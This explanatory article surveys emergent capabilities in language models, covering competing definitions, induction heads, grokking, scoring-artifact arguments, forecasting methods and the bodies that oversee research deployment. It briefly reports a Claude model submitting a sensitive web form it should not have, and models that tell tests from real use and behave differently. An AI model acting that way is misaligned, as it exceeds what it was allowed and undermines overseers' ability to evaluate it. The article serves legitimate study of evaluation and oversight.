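# Emergent capabilities in AI research deployment and how oversight bodies should respond

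## What an emergent capability is and who oversees AI research

An emergent capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an ability that was absent or negligible in earlier models, or in earlier versions of the same model, and that its developers did not specifically train for or predict. The word "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an ant colony, whose behaviour is hard to guess from watching one ant. AI companies build safeguards around what they think a model can do, so there may be no safeguard for an ability that nobody expected.

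Such abilities are often discovered during research deployment, which means using a model for testing, experiments or the developer's own work before or instead of general release. The people who can respond at that point are mostly the developer's staff and any outsiders it has given access.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that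 draws on over 100 experts.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and further training shapes how the model uses it. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score that serves as a reward or penalty for each attempt. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of whether a calculation is right or a program works. Developers then usually add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts.

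Programmers specify how the network learns, but no one writes in its abilities. These are later "discovered, not designed", in a phrase that CSET quotes. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding", though he concedes that he is exaggerating a little. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic each artificial neuron performs, but they cannot work out from it what the whole network will be able to do.

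Developers can forecast a model's average error at predicting text fairly well from its size and training computation, but it is much harder to foresee what a given error means for abilities such as legal reasoning or chemistry, so they test the model. CSET also points out that an evaluation can show that an ability is present but can rarely show that it is absent. A better prompt may later bring out an ability that the evaluation missed.

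### Three definitions of emergence

Much of the research literature follows Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who call an ability emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this definition, along with the objection that apparent jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. Three-digit addition is the usual example. Among versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), the model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition as an ability only at 175 billion parameters, which makes it emergent by their definition.

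"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" notes that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Better data or a different method can make the ability appear in smaller models. In one experiment the paper reviews, researchers fine-tuned models to write out their working when adding eight-digit numbers, and the technique began to help at only 40 million parameters.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence quite differently, drawing on complexity science. Under its definition, a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities and ignore the individual molecules. To show that a language model's ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would need to find a compact internal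 mechanism that explains the ability without reference to the individual weights. Test scores alone cannot show that such a mechanism exists. A sudden jump in scores is not evidence of one either, since a computer program with one missing line also fails completely until someone adds the line.

Addition shows how much work it takes to meet the standard. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analysed how three mid-sized models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* as a point on a kind of helix, which combines the value *a* with its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Each position is a pair of values, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), where *T* is the number of steps, so the helix needs only nine numbers, compared with the thousands a model holds internally for each word. To add, the model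 moves the two helices to the end of the sum, combines them into the helix for the answer and reads the answer off, much as moving a clock hand seven hours on from five o'clock gives twelve. When Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted the helix from the internal state of one model, GPT-J, performance suffered about as much as when they deleted the entire state.

This makes two-digit addition a fair candidate, but only a candidate, for emergence in the complexity scientists' sense. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) explains arithmetic in language models as many small rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. If this is right, much of the simplicity disappears. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, so the helix does not settle the question for the three-digit sums that made addition the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*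 (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) notes that researchers have yet to test most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list against this standard.

Safety practitioners use "emergent capability" more loosely, to mean one that nobody trained for or expected. In a much-discussed example from April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a new general-purpose model as "strikingly capable" at computer security in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. An outside summary of the same title (2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in handling code and in reasoning, not to targeted training. On that account, nobody trained for the skill, but it is harder to say whether anybody expected it, because even a striking result may have been forecast.

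Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, criticize the working sense of the term by asking what "not trained for" could mean. It could mean that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability, but someone would have to prove this, and researchers lack a method for doing so even when the data are public. Or it could mean that the data contained something relevant and the developers did not know, in which case training the model only showed them what was already on the web. This criticism seems right as a point about science, but it matters less for oversight. If a model learned to find software flaws from text whose significance nobody at the company had noticed, the company is just as unprepared as if the data had contained nothing relevant.

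The definitions classify the same cases differently. Eight-digit addition with written-out steps counts as emergent for Wei and colleagues, but not in the working sense, because researchers trained the models to do exactly that. GPT-3's three-digit addition met both definitions in 2020. A current model's might not meet the working sense, since developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on mathematics. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a small model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Wei and colleagues' definition does not apply, because no increase in size was involved, but the model is a possible case of emergence through compression. Here too, other researchers have argued that the model learned a collection of rules of thumb instead.

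This section's opening definition combines the comparison with earlier models from Wei and colleagues with the element of surprise from safety practice. It does not require a sudden jump or a known internal mechanism. Leaving out suddenness has support from outside AI. In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining mark and observes that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability as necessary or sufficient for it. The evidence on whether abilities arrive abruptly is a separate question.

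### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a persuasive lie but rarely write one.

Capabilities and tendencies need different measurements. In the usual statistical model of capability, the chance of success keeps rising the more ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, instead give each task a lower and an upper bound for a tendency such as risk aversion, because too little caution spoils some tasks and too much spoils others. They found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendency led to predictable differences in performance. Bengio and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound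 warm and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the change would not have shown up in capability tests alone.

A new behaviour is also different from a new ability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other cases, a Claude model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Filling in web forms is an old ability, and only its use in that situation was new. A model may also have an ability for months without using it unprompted, and observers may then mistake the first sighting of the behaviour for the arrival of the ability. The distinction matters because a company that finds a new ability has to ask who could misuse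 it and which safeguards are missing, whereas one that finds a new behaviour has to re-examine the model's training, or the instructions and tools it gave the model.

### Where an ability can surface

Developers can first test for emergent capabilities during training, using saved versions of the model called checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in which abilities appeared abruptly, at points that varied with the random starting weights, and sooner in larger models. In these tasks, each ability appeared when the network learned a recognisable attention pattern, meaning a regularity in which parts of the text the network draws on. Copying that pattern into an earlier checkpoint could produce the ability there too.

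The company and sometimes outsiders then evaluate the model. This evaluation overlaps with internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model, a stage the public rarely sees. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, discusses unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. For Claude Mythos Preview, that review included a 24-hour window of testing, which did not catch the most concerning behaviours, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and release decision).

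A company may then withhold a model from general release. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's leap in security skills as one of the main reasons. Such limited previews still count as research deployment. Even general release can be partial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. Fable, the generally available form, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. People also continue to discover capabilities after release. Users of earlier models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models much better at mathematics, with no further training.

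Research settings tend to bring out more of what a model can do than ordinary use does, partly because safeguards are often off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the protections that ship with released models. Models can also have wider access to tools. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

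Task length matters too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on security puzzles but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps, so short puzzles alone might have understated the change. Staff who use a model all day also give it jobs that no test designer thought of. The public does this on a far larger scale, so some abilities will surface only after release. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

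### Who oversees research deployment

An oversight body is any group with a duty to review a model's risks. What it can do depends heavily on its access to information, because developers keep much of what they know about a model's training, including what went wrong, inside the company. Most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

| Oversight body | What it can see | What it can order |
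|---|---|---|
| Company committee or board | Training records, internal tests, staff use and unreleased models | A delay, a restriction or a halt |
| Outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR | The models and records that the company agrees to share | Nothing; it can advise, and publish where its agreement allows |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Models that companies open to it, and the results of its own tests | Usually nothing; it can advise ministers and publish |
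| Regulator | Whatever the law obliges companies to disclose | Whatever the law provides for, such as reports, corrections or fines |

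## The view that new abilities appear abruptly and cannot be foreseen

Some researchers hold that certain abilities appear suddenly as developers build larger models or train them for longer, with little or no warning in the performance of earlier versions. If they are right, a developer can test one model thoroughly and still be surprised by the next. The view developed in 2022 in papers about models that are now far behind the leading ones. It has since drawn support from research on what changes inside a network during training.

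### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that developers can forecast a model's loss, which is its average error at predicting text. Loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces it by roughly the same factor, provided that data and parameters grow in step. This predictability makes investing in larger models less risky.

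Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models grow. Besides GPT-3's three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues cite the results of DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, when guessing would give 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

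Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a theory that goes further, treating learning as the acquisition of many separate units of ability, each of which may arrive abruptly. Because some units are useful far more often than others, they arrive at different times, and the sum of many small jumps looks like a smooth curve.

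An ability can also go unforeseen because nobody thinks to look for it, as Ganguli and colleagues point out. To illustrate this, they gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a use they consider wrong in itself. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool built for the purpose, and the model showed a similar racial bias. Accuracy rose with model size, so the experiment is better evidence that abilities can go unnoticed than that they appear suddenly.

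### The computation at which accuracy left chance

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of models and plotted accuracy on each task against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In most tasks, the prompt contained a few worked examples and the model received no further training. The researchers looked for accuracy that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance.

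One of the main examples for this view is a test called modified arithmetic, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as many.

| Test | Model family | Training operations when accuracy rose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
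| Modified arithmetic | LaMDA | 10²³ | 68 billion |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Meaning of a word in context (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably since passed 10²⁶ operations. That is about 5,000 times the training compute GPT-3 needed for the arithmetic test.

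The last row of the table is an example of experts misjudging what more computation could achieve. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computation.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and listed 67 as emergent. This fits the impression of Ganguli and colleagues that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. Nothing about the 67 tasks would have let anyone identify them beforehand. Performance was less likely to jump on mathematical tasks than on many others, although arithmetic had supplied the best-known early examples. The amount of computation used in training was not a reliable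 guide either. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more computation did not.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Wei and colleagues themselves found that on six tasks LaMDA's loss on the correct answers was already falling while its accuracy was still near chance, which supports the view that the jumps come from measurement. They reply that the falling loss gave no straightforward sign of when accuracy would rise sharply. Second, the models tested were far apart in scale. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ nearly 14-fold in training computation, and the two largest versions of Gopher about 40-fold. Performance may have risen quite gradually between those sizes, where no models were tested. This may make little difference to an oversight body, because a company that makes a similar leap from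 one model to the next will see only the performance before and after it.

### Induction heads

Researchers can save checkpoints close together during a single training run and examine the network's internals to see what changed. The best-known jump within a training run, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, involves induction heads, a type of attention head. An attention head is a part of the network that selects earlier tokens, usually words or parts of words, and brings information from them to the current position.

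An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model has to predict what comes next. The circuit has two stages:

1. A "previous-token head" attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The first C now carries the information that it followed B.
2. At the second B, the induction head, which sits in a later layer, looks for a token that followed an earlier B. It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

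The procedure works for any A, B and C, so a model can use it to complete an unusual name that it has seen only once, earlier in the same document.

According to Barez and colleagues, early in training the models predicted from how common each token was and gained nothing from the earlier A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the models began to predict C. To track the change, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This score changed sharply in the same period, while the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

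The two-stage design may explain the suddenness. An induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works, and the previous-token head's records do not help continue a pattern until an induction head uses them. To test whether forming the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues built the first stage into the network's design. Single-layer networks, which otherwise never learned to use context in this way, then did so, and deeper networks made the transition earlier.

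### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. Researchers have studied it most closely in small networks that learn modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, as with hours on a clock. They train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest.

The network soon gets nearly all the training sums right by memorising them, but does no better than chance on the test sums. Its test accuracy then stays flat for a long time before rising sharply. Anyone watching during the flat period would conclude that training had stopped achieving anything.

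In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens in between. The finished network places numbers on a circle, as GPT-J does in two-digit addition, and adds them with trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the remainder comes out automatically. Once the researchers knew this method, they measured how much of it was already in place at earlier checkpoints and found that it had grown steadily throughout the flat period.

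The jump came late because the memorised solution still dominated the network's output, so the growing general method made little difference to answers on unseen sums. Training usually includes weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the more efficient of two solutions. As the general method strengthened, the network lost the memorised answers and test accuracy rose quickly. Researchers also used this explanation to predict effects that nobody had yet observed, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when its training continues on too few examples. Experiments then confirmed that ungrokking occurs.

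Barez and colleagues call any such qualitative shift a "phase transition", a term from physics for changes like water freezing. They do not assume that a network's behaviour and its internal mechanisms change at the same time or at the same speed. Even induction heads may form less suddenly than they appear to. In controlled experiments, many heads gradually became induction-like, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

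These are the best-understood cases, and they concern small models and narrow skills. The networks in grokking experiments train repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas pretraining uses a vast and varied body of text. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large-scale pretraining. They cite similar sequences in language models, including one in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before factual knowledge improved quickly. But planning a cyberattack presumably draws on many more mechanisms than continuing a pattern or recalling a fact. The small cases show that hidden progress followed by a jump is possible, but they provide little evidence about how often it happens with the abilities that oversight bodies care about most.

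### How far jumps can be predicted

Bengio and colleagues accept that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They also report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such capabilities are, and that it is too early to tell whether new forecasting methods will help. In their example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Because this improvement came from a change in prompting, it is stronger evidence that abilities are hard to foresee than that they arrive abruptly with scale.

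If internal mechanisms form before behaviour changes, they might serve as an early warning. Barez and colleagues find that almost all the evidence for this is retrospective. As with grokking, researchers first studied the finished mechanism and then searched earlier checkpoints for traces of it. Developers cannot do this for an ability that no model has yet shown, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

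Researchers have made some forecasts of new abilities. In one line of work, they fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much sooner the ability appeared, and used the result to predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times the computation. Abilities also tend to appear at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run from different random starting weights, though some runs differ substantially. Barez and colleagues still judge that forecasting is underdeveloped for the broader jumps that matter for safety.

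### What holders of this view infer for oversight

According to Barez and colleagues, the main consequence is that testing intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the final model, and trends from smaller models give limited insight into larger ones. A reviewer who saw only the smaller versions of GPT-3 fail at three-digit sums would have had little reason to expect the largest to succeed.

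It seems to follow that companies should leave a safety margin, but the usual kind may not work. For example, a company might decide to add safeguards once a model scores within 20 points of a dangerous level. That helps if scores climb steadily, but if they stay near chance and then leap, a low score doesn't show that the model is far from that level. The company would then have to test more often or have safeguards ready before any test shows they are needed. Induction heads formed within about 2.5 billion tokens of training, so a developer testing every 10 billion tokens could have missed the whole transition and seen only its result.

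Ganguli and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation by people who hold extended conversations with a model, along with plans for changing the model in response to what they find. They also want tools that search for new abilities across many prompts, because a fixed set of tests can measure only the abilities that someone has already thought of. All this is expensive, and the view does little to reduce the cost, because while nobody can predict which abilities are likely to appear abruptly, an oversight body has to keep retesting for those that earlier tests did not detect.

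## The view that sudden jumps come from measurement and can be forecast

Other researchers think that many reported jumps come from the way tests are scored. On this view, a model's underlying skill improves steadily, but a strict test doesn't show the improvement until it is nearly complete. Developers could then predict an ability by measuring it more finely, and an oversight body could ask them for a forecast. The argument comes mainly from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Later experiments complicate it, though some also make progress toward usable forecasts.

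### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Many arithmetic tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has *k* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^*k*, and the average number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
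|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A developer who follows only the middle column sees almost no progress while *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then sees the score jump from 0.11 to 0.90 as *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.99. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss per token follows a power law, (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and accuracy on the whole answer is *p* to the power *k*. The formula is continuous, but for long answers its curve resembles the published jumps. They concede that real tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

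Multiple-choice tests also distort progress. A model gets a point only when it gives the correct option the highest probability, so that probability can rise slowly for a long time without changing the score.

Small tests and wide gaps between the model sizes tested also make the rise look more sudden. If *p* is 0.5 and an answer is ten tokens long, a model has about a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack the ability entirely.

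### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave the GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored on whole answers, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, every model scored better than chance, even on whole answers.

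They then examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the abilities themselves, they should appear under most reasonable scoring rules, but at most five of the 39 rules in use showed any sign of them. Two rules, exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a hand-labelled list.

The 92% figure shows where people had found jumps, but not whether those jumps would vanish under another scoring rule. To test that, the researchers needed the models' outputs. They could get these for Google's LaMDA, but PaLM and Gopher, which supplied some of the best-known examples, were private. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be correct, its jumps disappeared too. Schaeffer and colleagues also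 suspect that chance produced some of the reported jumps, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find one.

In the last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They had small networks compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. They got a similar effect by requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

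### When the strict score is the right one

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper says only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open whether others are real. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

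A more practical difficulty for oversight is that some harms happen only if every step succeeds. For those harms, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and gradual improvement on each step can produce a real jump in danger. If an attack needs 50 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.9, the whole attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

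The formula is only approximate in such cases, because an agent that can notice a mistake and try again does better than *p*^*k*, and one weakness may cause several steps to fail. Still, a developer who measures success on each step can at least estimate when an agent will be able to complete the whole task, whereas a count of completed attacks stays at zero until one succeeds.

Besides scoring, a test's mix of easy and hard questions can also produce false jumps. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhilin Zhao (2026) points out that if models get worse on the easy questions while improving on the hard ones, the total may stay flat and then rise. Zhao recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence, including using a continuous score, separating results by difficulty, trying different prompts and looking for internal changes that came before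 the visible one.

### Plotting ability against loss

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the results against each model's pretraining loss instead of its size or training computation.

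Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained briefly. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese examination test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K), it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. It then improved gradually, so these results support a threshold more than a sudden jump.

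Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option and found the same flat stretch and turning point. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this did not reflect progress on the task. With four options, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75 (lower is better) without knowing anything. A model that makes confident guesses at random scores worse, and can improve simply by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because a Brier score can improve smoothly without the model learning the task.

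The result gives some support to both sides. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss, because there is no trend to extend. But once one model has crossed the threshold, the ability becomes easier to forecast in other models. If loss falls with size as *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, a model reaches a threshold η at size *N* = *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). Developers can forecast loss well, so they can also forecast when a larger model will reach η.

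That works only for models trained with the same recipe, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. The figure of 2.2 therefore does not apply to another company's models. Fine-tuning can also improve performance on tests such as MMLU without further pretraining.

### Luck between training runs

Most studies of scale train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

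At many network sizes, nearly all the runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed on the longer sums. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones.

Training only one model at each size can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. A company that trains one model at each size will probably see a failure at the smallest size and a success at the largest, and may conclude that models gain the ability at the middle size. Another company using the same method with different random seeds could see the ability first appear at a smaller or larger size.

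Zhao and colleagues dispute both older accounts. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, the runs still split into two groups, so a strict scoring rule did not cause the split. They also found that the smallest size that can succeed is below the size at which a typical run succeeds. Networks with one or two layers failed with every seed. A successful group appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs at that size still failed. There was a real threshold, but a study with one run per size would probably have put it in the wrong place.

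The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a published model, randomised its last layers and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When 5% of the new training data came from MMLU questions, nearly all the runs scored close to zero. At 10% they split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, and above 20% all scored at or above the level of guessing. A version three times as large did so consistently with only 10%. Much of the difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability. It is uncertain how far the pattern extends to skills such as planning an attack.

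Timing also varies with the random seed, and a small model may never learn the ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly published models. Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some runs of smaller models never did. A forecast for one large training run should therefore be a probability, and a developer who trains only one model will find it hard to tell whether an unexpected result came from a bad forecast or from chance.

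### Forecasting large models from small ones

The oldest difficulty with forecasting is that small models score zero on hard tests. One remedy is to measure the probabilities that models assign to answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers used small models to decide which of 25 bodies of training text would work best in a large one. When they used continuous scores based on probabilities, several common tests were more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the large model's computation. This helps a developer choose training data, which is an easier problem than predicting how capable the large model will be.

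A method from November 2026 addresses the harder problem. In experiments by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, small models received help with each question, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers gave the help in three ways:

- They showed the model the first part of a worked solution.
- They showed it the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
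- They let a stronger model influence its choice of each token.

More help affected accuracy much as more scale did. The researchers therefore fitted a single S-shaped curve to both, in which accuracy depends on β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃. *C* is the logarithm of training computation (or of model size), *H* is the amount of help, and the three β values are estimated from the data. The curve also has a floor, for models that score near zero, and a ceiling. To forecast a large model's score without help, they set *C* to that model's value and *H* to zero.

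The main test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the performance of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The large model solved 25.9% of GSM8K's problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

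Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use such curves to anticipate the scale at which dangerous capabilities appear. This is the most promising answer so far to the claim that a run of zero scores gives no warning. But the researchers tested the method on mathematics and expert examination questions, and the large models already existed when they made their forecasts. The main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. The researchers expect the method to extend to long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, but they have not tested this. Using the method on a dangerous task would also require someone to write worked solutions for it.

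Asking a capable language model for a forecast does not seem to help. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again (2026)* compares such forecasts with the simple rule that the latest score will not change. Given only the curve so far, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all did slightly worse than this rule overall, though the differences were within the margin of error. They were far too optimistic on flat stretches. In cases where no gain of more than 1% followed, Claude Opus 5 predicted one 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a specialised curve-forecasting network.

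### Forecasting when an ability will appear

The most thoroughly scored forecasts predict when a capability will emerge within a training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) objects that earlier researchers proposed warning signs without measuring how far in advance they appeared or how often they were wrong. Howe's experiments use induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern and depend on a previous-token head that forms first. Howe therefore treats the formation of the previous-token head as a warning that induction heads will follow.

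Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language. The ability to copy repeated patterns appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a previous-token head reached a set strength. The order in which the models set off the alarm closely matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training needed to reach it.

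An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. By then the jump was already under way. A high correlation can make an alarm look useful even when it leaves no time to act, so Howe reports both the correlation and the lead time.

Three further tests asked whether the rule would hold up on new runs:

1. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide and checked it on the other 15. The ability appeared within the interval every time.
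2. With the rule fixed in advance, Howe trained ten wider networks on text with less repetition. All ten forecasts were right.
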